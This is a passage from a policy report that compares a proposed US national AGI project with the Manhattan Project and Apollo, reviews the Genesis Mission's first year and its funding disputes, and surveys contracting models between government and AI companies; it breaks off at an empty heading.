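According to Radio Free Asia, the commissioners now want independent security assessments and time-limited permits for some American uses of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These uses are critical infrastructure, national security and work with sensitive personal data. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), relaying CNBC, reports that the commissioners found the Chinese military seeking Nvidia's best chips. They also judged that China still had far less computing power, mainly because of American export controls.

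They have also made a new proposal to address the shortage that the DX rating was meant to overcome. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales did not use up chip-making and AI capacity that the United States needed, including advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and packaging. Domestic customers would keep their places in the queue.

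## Where the Manhattan Project and Apollo comparisons hold and fail

The commissioners who asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program" did not describe how it would be organised. The original was mostly a construction project. The Army hired companies to build several kinds of factory at once because nobody knew which would work. Apollo was larger and slower, and NASA ran it in public.

### How the two programmes worked

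Deborah Stine compared the costs of the two programmes in a 2009 Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. She wrote it for members of Congress, some of whom wanted a Manhattan Project for energy.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
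| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Average per year in 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1% | 2.2% |
| Peak workforce | about 125,000 | about 400,000 |
| Lead agency | Army Corps of Engineers | NASA |

The Manhattan workforce figure is for June 1944 and comes from *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, by the nuclear historian Wellerstein (2013). NASA's figure for Apollo includes the staff of more than 20,000 companies and universities. Spending on both programmes peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, slightly below Barnett and Scher's figure of half a percent. Apollo took a much bigger share of the federal budget because the government was spending less than 20 percent of GDP in 1966, compared with about 40 percent at the end of the war.

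General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. He answered to a small committee under Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, and through it to the secretary of war and the president. Most members of Congress did not know what they were funding. The government owned the main sites, and companies and universities ran them. Du Pont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. According to Wellerstein, Oak Ridge and Hanford took about 80 percent of the money and Los Alamos 4 percent.

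Much of the money went on trying several methods at once. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up less than one percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Groves paid for three ways of doing it:

- gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers that the lighter atoms cross slightly faster;
- electromagnetic separation, in which magnets bend the paths of lighter atoms more sharply;
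- thermal diffusion, which uses the tendency of lighter atoms to drift towards a hot surface.

None of the uranium enrichment methods produced enough on its own in time, so the engineers fed the partly enriched output of one plant into the next. The project also pursued plutonium as a separate route to a bomb. In 1944 the scientists discovered that plutonium from the reactors would start its chain reaction too early in the simplest bomb design, which fires one piece of metal into another. They switched to squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives, and tested that design successfully in July 1945.

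The costs rose accordingly. The original estimate for 1942 to 1944 was about $148 million. In December 1942, Bush guessed $400 million, which was still less than a fifth of the eventual total.

NASA could settle more of its choices on paper. It considered three ways of reaching the Moon and in 1962 chose the one in which a small lander separates from the main spacecraft in lunar orbit. It contracted out the main parts to different companies, including Boeing, North American Aviation, Douglas and Grumman. The Saturn V rockets were the most expensive part, at $6.4 billion, and the lunar modules cost $2.2 billion. An Apollo office in Washington directed the work of NASA centres in Alabama, Texas and Florida. According to a NASA history, Apollo's leaders knew they were pioneers in managing large programmes as well as in space travel. The first landing came eight years after Kennedy asked for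 it.

### Testing the comparison

| Feature | Manhattan Project | Apollo | A US AGI project in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known science | Mostly, with serious gaps in production and design | Yes | Partly; the methods work, but there is no theory of general intelligence |
| Clear finish line | A working bomb | A Moon landing and safe return | No agreed test |
| Single customer | The government | The government | The government, alongside a huge private market |
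| Control of scarce inputs | Strong | Strong | Weak; companies hold the chips, and many are made abroad |
| Secrecy | Strict, with serious leaks | Little | Commercial secrets behind public products |
| A real rival | Much weaker than Americans feared | Yes | Yes in AI generally, unproven for AGI |
| Private industry already ahead | No | No | Yes |

Physicists understood by 1942 why a chain reaction should be possible, but they did not know how to produce enough material for a bomb. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, an essay about Richard Rhodes's history of the project, warns against treating the remaining work as "engineering details", because the scientists met many unforeseen obstacles, including the plutonium problem. AI developers, by contrast, can improve models fairly reliably by using more computing power and data, but they have no theory of which abilities a general intelligence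 needs or when a model will acquire them.

The goal is also harder to define. A bomb test has a clear result, whereas the commission's own definition of AGI contained two very different standards. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* argues that AI is a long-term effort across a whole society, with no endpoint like a bomb or a Moon landing. This is a good objection to the idea of winning at AI in general, but a weaker one to a national AGI project, because a government could pick a test and fund work until a system passed it. Aschenbrenner's standard, a system that can do an AI researcher's job, would be one such test, but he forecasts that the project would speed up at that point rather than end.

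Stine's comparison with energy research shows why the customer matters. In 1977, a few years after the first oil crisis, President Carter called the effort to solve the energy problem the "moral equivalent of war". Between 1974 and 2008 the government spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on energy technology, more than it spent on Apollo, but most observers considered the results worse. Private buyers had to want the technology, and it had to be clean and reliable as well as cheap. Congress had created a corporation to make synthetic fuels, but it closed in 1986 after oil prices fell. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* describes a 2010 research paper that makes a similar point, that neither the Manhattan Project nor Apollo needed large numbers of people and companies to adopt what it produced.

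An AGI project could resemble either kind of programme. If the government wanted a system for its own intelligence agencies and armed forces, it would be the only customer, as it was for the bomb. If it wanted AGI to raise productivity throughout the economy, it would face many of the problems of the energy programmes.

Groves had much stronger control over materials than the government now has over chips. The Army bought uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, and the Treasury lent it more than 14,000 tons of silver for the magnets at Oak Ridge because copper was scarce. According to a September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, governments can track nuclear material much more easily than the components of AI. Chips are expensive and hard to make, which gives officials some ability to control them, but companies use the same chips for AGI research and everyday customer service. A DX rating could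 redirect American orders but would not give the government comparable control of the supply.

Apollo had the most genuine rival, since the Soviet Union was also trying to send people to the Moon, although its giant rocket failed on all four launches. China is a serious competitor in AI, but the evidence that it is racing to AGI remains thin. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race back to 2017 and describes how companies have used them since. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The article acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe in the race. The companies' motives are a reason to check the claim that China is racing to AGI, but they do not show that it is false.

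The comparison fails most clearly on the role of private industry. No company in 1942 had a better bomb programme than the government's. A column in Mint calls the two undertakings "polar opposites" because the government started and oversaw the bomb project and understood the science. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* notes that companies also did much of the work on uranium and lunar modules, but that officials planned, scheduled and coordinated it and rarely bought anything off the shelf. Officials have no such role in AGI development. Zhang's *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* describes Washington as a customer queuing for technology it neither controls nor understands.

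The historian Adam Tooze, writing in the Financial Times in autumn 2026, considers the Manhattan Project the ideal type of industrial policy led by state experts. It began the era of publicly funded research at big universities. The AI boom grew out of the later shift from public to private research budgets, and Wall Street increasingly funds it. In his view, the White House is invoking a system of state science that Trump's administration opposes. This is a fair criticism of the rhetoric, but it doesn't rule out a government rebuilding such a system.

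### When is a goal only resources away?

Money could speed up the bomb project because physicists had already divided the problem into parts. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how anyone could tell when AGI had reached the same stage. They argued that if the US government had spent 40 percent of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because the basic science was too immature and nobody would have known what to spend the money on.

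Levin and Maas describe a problem by its "surface area", meaning how many people can usefully work on it at the same time. A problem with a small surface area needs one theoretical breakthrough after another, and hiring thousands more researchers doesn't help much. As scientists divide the problem into well-defined parts, its surface area grows, until a very large budget would be enough to finish the job within a few years. They call the period when this is possible the "runway", and a crash programme during it a "sprint".

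They considered three possibilities: the runway lay ahead, the field had already reached it without most people noticing, or AGI would arrive through one sudden discovery and there would never be a runway. In 2020 they thought the first most likely, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even several billion dollars a year, even though five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion and could have paid for a sprint if someone had made a convincing case.

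Governments can also misjudge when to start a sprint to AGI. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued something like AGI. Levin and Maas conclude that the agency wrongly believed AGI was close enough to reach by sprinting. They add that even if nine sprints out of ten were premature, the tenth would matter enormously. A state that thinks it can sprint will also suspect that its rivals can, and may therefore start early.

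They proposed six signs to watch, two of which are plain to see in 2026. The first is capital intensity, meaning that progress depends more on things money can buy, such as chips, than on rare insights. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson described two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, limited only by money and physical inputs (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). The second is the behaviour of people with inside knowledge, and the evidence on this has reversed since 2020. Amazon alone has pledged up to $50 billion for AI and supercomputing infrastructure for US government customers, according to Zhang's article. But investors also expect profits from systems that fall well short of AGI, so their spending is weaker evidence than a government's would be.

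Feedback speed, another of the signs, is mixed. A computer can check a piece of code or a mathematical proof quickly, but a frontier training run can take months, and tests of whether an AI can run a company or a laboratory take longer. There are fewer parallel approaches than AI companies, because most of the companies train large neural networks on text and then refine them by trial and error. If that method has a limit, they will all reach it, whereas Groves's uranium and plutonium routes, had they failed, would probably have done so for different reasons.

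The last two signs would be the most useful to a finance ministry, but both are incomplete. Researchers have measured how a model's errors in predicting text fall as computing power and data increase. Levin and Maas wanted a similar formula for AGI, but nobody can convert a lower prediction error into a date or a price for AGI. They also wanted a list of sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI. Aschenbrenner proposes automating AI research first, which is one very large step, and leaves the automated researchers to work out the rest.

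The field therefore looks much closer to the runway than it did in 2020, but a government still couldn't work out what a sprint would need. A government sprint would also add less than Levin and Maas assumed, because they defined a sprint as a programme effectively too large for private funders, and private companies have since begun something very similar.

### What defenders and critics take from the history

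The strongest argument for the comparison is about construction. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, emphasises that soldiers built the secret cities and guarded the sites where the scientists worked. Wellerstein's figures support this argument, as they show that most of the spending went on factories. Frontier AI also needs enormous buildings and power supplies, so the government could contribute a great deal without knowing more about algorithms than the companies do. An essay in the journal of the Alexander Hamilton Society similarly argues that AGI is a supreme national interest and that the Genesis Mission has no means of coordinating industry on the necessary scale.

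This is a good argument for government help with sites, electricity and security. It is a weaker argument for a state-directed project, because the Army built its cities for factories that no company would otherwise have built, while AI companies are already building their own facilities.

The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues instead that talent and steady research funding made the Manhattan Project possible, and that China is now following this example better than the United States. A government could act on that lesson with the lowest level of state involvement.

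Gibbons identifies three neglected parts of the nuclear analogy: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She finds the analogy useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility, and notes that some other nuclear states require more than one person to approve a launch. But the analogy is misleading about how the harm happens. A nuclear weapon can kill huge numbers of people within half an hour of an order, while most of the damage from a released model comes later, when people use it to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, for example.

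Gibbons wants the US government to have space and time to deal with these threats, which is hard to reconcile with the deadline that "Manhattan Project" implies. Her contrast over release applies less well to a secret state project, which might never publish its model. Her worry about concentrated power would apply more strongly to such a project, though an official would hold that power instead of a chief executive.

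### After Germany stopped being a threat

Wellerstein would accept another Manhattan Project only in response to a threat comparable to the Nazi bomb that Americans feared. Someone who expects AGI to be decisive in war could argue that China's progress meets that condition. But the original fear was mistaken, because German officials had decided in 1942 against a full bomb programme and their scientists never had the money or staff to build a weapon.

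The German threat had largely subsided early in the project, as an opinion piece in Common Dreams argues, but the Americans didn't know it until late 1944, when investigators following the Allied armies found German scientific papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb, but almost everyone else stayed.

Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. By then, Wellerstein writes, officials had come to assume that they would use the bomb whether or not the enemy had one, and the target had shifted from Germany to Japan. Fewer than a dozen people had a say in wartime policy on the bomb. Scientists in Chicago tried to start a discussion of the change in purpose, but the people in charge did not take their proposals seriously. In July, 70 scientists signed Leo Szilard's petition on the bomb's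 use against Japan, but it had no effect.

The Manhattan Project continued after Germany turned out to have no bomb partly because of momentum, but officials could also cite the ongoing war with Japan. They had never decided in advance what they would do if there were no German bomb. The founders of a national AGI project could avoid this by writing down what evidence about China would lead them to slow down, and who would have the authority to act on it.

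### The spies

No German or Japanese spy got inside the Manhattan Project, according to *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Energy Department history published by OSTI. Germany and Japan were the enemies that most worried the project's security officers, but Wellerstein attributes this success largely to the weakness of Axis intelligence in the United States. The Soviet Union, an ally with a far larger spy network, had heard of Anglo-American interest in a bomb by September 1941, almost a year before the Army set up its project.

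In April 1942, after British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on fission, the young Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin to warn him of the danger. The silence, which Szilard had urged on Fermi, protected the details of the work but revealed that there was something to hide.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the Los Alamos theory group, gave the Soviets detailed information about the bomb's design. The physicist Theodore Hall and the Army machinist David Greenglass also passed on secrets from the laboratory, and none of the three knew about the others. Los Alamos National Laboratory names a fourth spy, the Army technician Oscar Seborer, whose role became public only in 2019. Most such spies volunteered out of political conviction, so better pay would not have stopped them.

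The Manhattan Project's own historians did not know about the Soviet spying. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) describes a page from 1944 in which they wrote that prompt investigation had kept any substantial information from getting out. The security agents were inventive, and one worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years, but the Energy Department's historians now think it highly unlikely that anyone could have kept the Soviets out altogether. They estimate that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The first Soviet device, exploded in August 1949, was almost identical to the one the Americans had tested four years earlier.

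Even with the stolen bomb design, the Soviet Union had to build reactors and produce its own plutonium. A thief who copied the weights of a finished AGI would need only enough chips to run it, so a leak as large as the one at Los Alamos could erase most of a national AGI project's lead at once.

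## The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission consists of about 300 separate research teams that apply AI to problems in physics, energy, biology and other sciences. The Department of Energy leads it and runs the national laboratories, several of which grew out of the Manhattan Project. President Trump compared the mission to the Manhattan Project when he founded it, but the earlier project had a single product to deliver, the atomic bomb. General Groves, who directed it, received a growing budget until he delivered the bomb.

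### The order of November 2025

Trump created the mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. An executive order tells federal agencies how to use powers and money they already have. This one, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), aims to "accelerate the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery". Federal agencies have gathered scientific data for decades, and Trump described this data as the largest such collection in the world. He told the Department of Energy to train scientific models on it and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as software or laboratory machines.

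Chris Wright, the energy secretary, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, share leadership of the mission. Wright builds and runs it inside his department, while Kratsios gives it general direction and brings in other agencies. The order let Wright hand the daily work to a political appointee. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, is the mission's director.

The order came with no budget, and in seven places it makes its tasks depend on money from Congress. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, points out that an executive order can't provide new funding or legal authority, so the full plan depends on Congress, other agencies and private partners. The order also gives Wright no power to make companies or scientists take part.

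### The platform

The teams are meant to share a set of tools called the American Science and Security Platform.

The mission is built on computing power from the national laboratories' supercomputers and from secure cloud services. Scientists have mostly used the laboratory machines for simulation, calculating from the equations of physics how a plasma, a material or a warhead should behave. Training large AI models takes different chips in very large numbers, and the government does not have enough of them. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that Gil has been particularly vocal about the gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity. The mission therefore also relies on the computers of large technology companies.

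The second part is data. Under the order, the platform can hold federal datasets, open datasets, private datasets that companies agree to share, and synthetic data from simulations. Gil told FedScoop in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that a dataset isn't ready for AI just because people can download it. For example, two laboratories may record the same measurement in different units and formats, or leave out how they calibrated the instrument. Teams have prepared hundreds of datasets and set common standards for them, but Gil says a huge amount of work remains.

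The department then trains foundation models for particular fields of science. A foundation model is a large model that users can adapt to many tasks. The familiar ones learn mostly from text, but the order calls for "domain-specific" ones, which might learn from protein structures or the properties of alloys. Gil wants some of them to learn from simulation results. A model trained on enough results can predict new ones, so scientists can use the supercomputer only for the few cases that look promising. They still need to check the predictions, which are approximate. The platform is also to include more conventional software for simulation and design.

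AI agents connect these tools. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes Gil's hope that agents will carry out the whole scientific method, from forming hypotheses and designing experiments to running simulations and analysing results. He spoke of making research a hundred times faster, but he was promoting a programme he directs, and agents can only speed up the steps that happen on a computer.

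In a robotic laboratory, machines prepare and measure samples, and software uses each result to choose the next experiment. The order gave Wright 240 days to find out which federal laboratories and factories could work this way. It also requires him to vet the platform's users, protect classified material and settle who owns inventions from AI-directed experiments.

### One project, from data to experiment

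One of the larger awards went to a team led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that wants AI to help run particle accelerators, which produce beams of fast particles for studying matter. A single accelerator can have up to a million control variables, according to UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*, which relays a report by Science News.

The team already has an AI assistant for accelerators and plans to extend it to more facilities. The team will also build digital twins, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular machine, which engineers keep up to date with measurements from the real one.

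The work on the platform would go roughly as follows. The laboratories collect records of past settings and the resulting beams in a common format, so that data from one accelerator can help with another. Supercomputers simulate conditions in which the accelerators have rarely or never run. The team trains the twin on both kinds of data. A scientist who needs a narrower beam asks the assistant, which tries many settings on the twin and discards those that would lose the beam or strain the equipment. The best remaining settings go to the real accelerator. If the beam differs from the prediction, the team uses the difference to correct the twin.

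The benefit would mostly be saved time. Northeastern University leads a similar project at a facility for rare isotopes in Michigan and hopes to free hundreds of research hours a year. The Berkeley team has a more ambitious goal, a shared system that can run and design accelerators autonomously, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). A twin is least reliable where there is little past data, and a wrong setting could also do the most damage there, so operators will have good reason to keep approving unusual changes themselves.

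Other teams are still at the first step. Researchers at the University of California San Diego plan to make the database of known RNA structures five times larger, so that models trained on it can help design hardier crops and useful microbes. RNA carries genetic instructions, and the shapes it folds into affect what it does.

### The first year against the deadlines

The order set Wright six main deadlines.

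| Deadline | What the energy secretary had to do |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Send Kratsios a list of at least 20 scientific challenges |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify computing resources in government and industry |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more securely |
| 22 July 2026 | Review which laboratories could run AI-directed experiments |
| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on one challenge |
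| 24 November 2026 | Report to the president on progress and results |

The department published 26 challenges on 12 February, according to *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by Clare Zhang (2026) for the American Institute of Physics (AIP). This was within the 30 days the order gave Kratsios to expand Wright's list. By December there were 33 challenges.

Outsiders can't easily check whether most of the other deadlines were met, because an official can identify, plan or review something without telling the public. The August demonstration matters most, since it would show that the parts of the platform work together. In July the department promised its grant winners access to the platform. FedScoop's review of the first year says that the department has unveiled the platform, but doesn't mention a demonstration on any of the challenges. The order only required Wright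 to "seek" to hold one. The annual report goes to the president, and the order doesn't require anyone to publish it.

In December 2025 the Department of Energy awarded $320 million to start building the Genesis Mission's platform, largely at the national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). In March 2026 it invited teams to compete for another $293 million. The department said first-phase grants would pay $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months of work, and second-phase grants $6 million to $15 million over three years. Teams could apply for either phase, and successful first-phase teams can compete for larger grants later.

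The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 submissions. Gil told Axios in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that this was about two and a half times the response to the department's next largest call. On 22 July the department chose 278 projects, roughly one for every 18 submissions. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest project, worth $60 million over three years, uses AI to help deliver nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. The others average less than $1 million each.

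In October the department added twelve second-phase projects, totaling $159 million, and six small ones, bringing its total to 297 projects. UA.News puts the department's first-year spending at $434 million. The July and October awards alone come to about that much, so the figure seems to leave out the $320 million from December 2025.

The department also announced a fellowship in October, as the order had asked. From 2027 it will support 100 doctoral students who combine their own scientific field with AI training, at a starting cost of $20 million. They will spend one summer at a national laboratory and another at a company. The department wants students to finish their doctorates in four years instead of six or seven.

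Japan is the main foreign partner. According to the Potomac Officers Club, the department and two Japanese ministries started a $1 billion joint research effort in June 2026, with shared teams from American laboratories and Japanese institutions. Their first project is laboratory systems that run on AI and robotics, so Japan is contributing to the part of the platform that needs specialised machinery as well as computing.

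### Doubling research productivity

The goal of doubling productivity within a decade comes from the department's leaders, as the order sets no productivity target. Doubling productivity in that time would take growth of about 7 percent a year.

Gil relates the goal to the country's total research spending, which he puts at $1 trillion a year, according to Black Engineer's *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements*. The department's $434 million is about 0.04 percent of that, so its grants could double national productivity only if companies and universities across the country adopted the methods the teams develop. Government energy research faced the same problem after the 1970s.

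It is also unclear what the department would count. Trump asked for annual updates on measurable scientific advances, publications and prototypes. Publications are the easiest to count but probably the worst measure, because AI can help people write more papers without discovering more. New drugs or reactors would be a better measure, but they can take more than ten years to develop, and it would be hard to separate the mission's effect from that of the AI tools companies sell to scientists anyway. Without a baseline and a measure, nobody could say in 2035 whether the mission had met its goal.

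The first year won't be enough to settle the matter either, because most of the projects have nine-month grants starting in July 2026 and will have results in 2027 at the earliest. The large numbers so far are for applications, partners and money.

### What the $5 billion consists of

The 278 projects account for only about $300 million of the more than $5 billion in federal commitments that the White House announced in July. The rest comes from more than 15 agencies, which are contributing research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities, according to *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) counts 20 agencies and gives some of the amounts. The Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget, and NASA's head estimated over $100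 million across several years. With the Energy Department's own awards, these amounts come to a little under $2 billion, most of it from a fiscal year that had not yet begun.

Companies and other partners have promised another $2.5 billion, much of it in computing time, access to models, and tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for). Google, for example, offered $40 million in tokens and cloud credits. Such contributions are useful to scientists, but they probably cost the company less than their stated value.

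Little of the Energy Department's own spending was new. In *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, traces most of the money for the December awards and the March call to the department's regular budget or to funds that the laboratories can spend on research of their choice. Some of it paid for work that the department was already supporting. The main new money came from the 2025 tax and spending law, which Congress passed before the mission existed. The law gave $150 million to civilian AI for science and $115 million to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that looks after nuclear weapons. Even if all of that went into the two rounds, it covered less than half of their funding.

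The White House tried to change this in its 2027 budget request, which sought $1.2 billion for an Office of AI and Quantum that the department had created in a November 2025 reorganisation (McKenzie, 2025, *FYI science policy briefs*). Both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November 2026 the Senate's appropriators proposed a ceiling that would let officials spend up to roughly $467.8 million on Genesis work across three of the department's offices, but not move more money into it. In the meantime a stopgap law kept the department at its 2026 funding level until midnight on 11 December.

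Gil wants Congress to appropriate more money for research and to write the mission into law with support from both parties. He says the mission will take a decade and can't reach its intended scale unless Congress adopts it. Without such a law, a future president could end it by signing another executive order.

### The dispute over diverted funds

Some scientists think the mission is growing at their expense. In a petition, *Support for research in nuclear physics*, physicists say that researchers in the department's nuclear physics programme learned that most of their research budgets would probably fall by a third in 2026, although Congress had funded the programme well. They blame this partly on the Genesis Mission having no appropriation of its own, and partly on the department, which took Congress's instruction to favour running large facilities as a reason to cut research. The signatories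 say they are excited about using AI, but they object that the facilities "cannot run without us".

Physicists had worried since the department's reorganisation. The science journalist Adrian Cho reported at the time that observers feared the Office of Science, which funds research ranging from biofuels to particle physics, would shrink as officials carved out new offices.

Clare Zhang (2026), who interviewed Gil in November, writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that he "pushed back on reports" that his office was diverting research funds. He concedes that money limits the mission and says Congress should provide more.

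Whether funds have been diverted depends partly on what counts as diversion. Some of the spending went to projects that the department already supported and simply gave the Genesis name, which took nothing from other scientists. But the Office of Science had about $8.2 billion when the mission began and about the same in 2026, so the physicists are right that a new $293 million open competition had to displace something, apart from whatever the 2025 law covered. They also give another explanation for the cuts in nuclear physics, however, and the department's accounts for each programme would be needed to show how much of the loss came from the mission.

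The administration's budget request for 2027 gave them more cause for concern. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Request Narrative SC Overview* asks for $7,138.8 million for the Office of Science, a cut of $1,101.2 million, and names AI as a primary focus. The proposed AI and quantum office would have received slightly more than the Office of Science would have lost. In a briefing published by AAU, an association of research universities, the Energy Sciences Coalition calculated that the main research programmes would lose $890 million, or 34 percent. Fusion was the only major discipline that would not be cut.

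Other agencies faced cuts as well. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, welcomed the Genesis competition but worried that the same budget would cut the National Science Foundation, which funded decades of the research behind today's AI, by 55 percent. *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) describes how Farren Isaacs, a biologist at Yale, learned in January that the federal programme whose grant he hoped to renew was ending. He then won Genesis money to design synthetic genomes with AI, which his laboratory was already doing. A colleague whose work was equally good but did not need AI would not have had that option.

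### How far it is an AGI project

Nothing in the public record shows that the Genesis Mission is trying to build AGI. The order doesn't mention AGI, and the models it calls for each cover a particular scientific field. The teams get their general-purpose models from companies, which also decide how to train the next ones. The department described its grants as advancing "AI" in July and "Super Intelligence" in October, but the change followed Trump's renaming order.

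The mission therefore remains at the lowest level of state involvement, though some of the agencies' contributions may go through purchase contracts, which are one level higher.

The Genesis Mission could also speed up AI research. Trump's order refers to a "dramatic acceleration in AI development", and AI research is itself a kind of science. Agents that can form hypotheses, write code and analyse results in physics could eventually do the same for AI, which is the step that Aschenbrenner expected to lead to superintelligence. Two of the October projects are close to AI research. Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, wants to cut the time needed for some chip design from months to minutes, and Argonne National Laboratory will use AI to write and check scientific software for supercomputers. Both projects serve other sciences, so any help they gave to AI developers would be a side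 effect.

The other reason is that the public record has gaps. The Pentagon's $1.3 billion for 2027 is the largest amount officials have itemised, and some military work will be classified. A secret AGI effort inside the mission would still need far more AI computing power than Gil says the government has, so it would probably have to use the companies' machines, and the companies would know about it.

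The mission could move closer to AGI without a new order, because Wright reviews the list of challenges every year and could add AI research to it. The obstacle would be money, since Congress has so far refused the White House's much smaller request for AI and quantum science.

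## How government and AI companies could share the work

A national AGI project would probably depend on companies' computers, as the Genesis Mission does, so its founders would need to decide what the companies would get in return. American agencies already have several ways of working with private firms on large technical projects.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who owns the result | Who decides on release | Who bears the loss |
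|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor-operated laboratory | The state | The state, though the operator can often keep patents | The state | The state |
| Milestone contract | Both | The company | The company | Mostly the company |
| Advance purchase | The state, on delivery | The company | The company, once a regulator approves | The company, unless the state also funded development |
| Other transaction | Negotiable | Negotiable | Negotiable | Negotiable |
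| Federal land and power | The company | The company | The company | The company and its lenders |
| Public shareholding | The state buys shares | The company | The company's managers | All shareholders, including the state |

### Laboratories that contractors run

Most national laboratories are still government-owned and contractor-operated, as the Manhattan Project's main sites were. The government covers the operator's costs and usually adds a fee, although Du Pont took a profit of only one dollar for its work at Hanford. Under the Energy Department's standard terms, the government owns the data and software that the staff produce, which would probably include a model's weights.

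The state can also replace a laboratory's operator without losing the staff. In 2018, after years of safety problems at Los Alamos, the US Department of Energy gave the contract to run the lab to a new group, and most employees kept their jobs.

The weakness is that the operator has little of its own money at stake, so taxpayers pay for its mistakes. Special terms also take extra paperwork. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026), the agreement with the group that runs the physics laboratory, needed a new clause with rules that apply only to Genesis work, and the laboratory must pass those rules on to its subcontractors. A frontier developer might agree to run an AGI laboratory but keep its best methods out of it, because the state would own what its staff wrote there.

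A laboratory can reduce this problem by sharing ownership of inventions. Ames National Laboratory in Iowa hosts a research hub on critical materials. The hub's team members contribute cash or work and co-own the resulting inventions. Affiliates pay a fee and hear early about inventions they could license.

### Paying by results

In 2006 NASA needed a new way to carry cargo to the International Space Station. It left the spacecraft design to two companies, SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler, and offered them fixed payments for reaching agreed steps, such as passing a design review, making a test flight or raising a certain sum from investors. Rocketplane Kistler couldn't raise its share of the funding, so NASA ended the agreement in 2007, after paying the company about $32 million, and then brought in Orbital Sciences.

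NASA eventually paid SpaceX $396 million and Orbital $288 million, and the two companies covered more than half of the total cost. SpaceX reached the station in 2012 and Orbital in 2013. Both kept their rockets and could sell launches to other customers. NASA later estimated that developing SpaceX's rocket by the agency's usual methods would have cost at least $1.7 billion, while SpaceX had spent about $300 million.

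A company can lose heavily on a fixed-price contract. Boeing signed one in 2014 to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, and by 2025 it had lost about $2 billion on the work.

A milestone contract for AGI would be harder to write, because AGI has no agreed test and a company that knew the test in advance would train its model to pass it. The government could keep the tests secret and change them between payments. It could also leave some later steps undefined at first. ARPA-H, the US agency for ambitious health research, sets a fixed price for each milestone in its *Sample Other Transaction (OT) Agreement* (2026), but it also uses flexible milestones and splits costs with its partners in some agreements.

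Milestone contracts also depend on the company having other customers. SpaceX invested its own money because it expected to sell launches to satellite companies. AI developers also have a large private market, but only for models they are free to sell.

### Buying before the product exists

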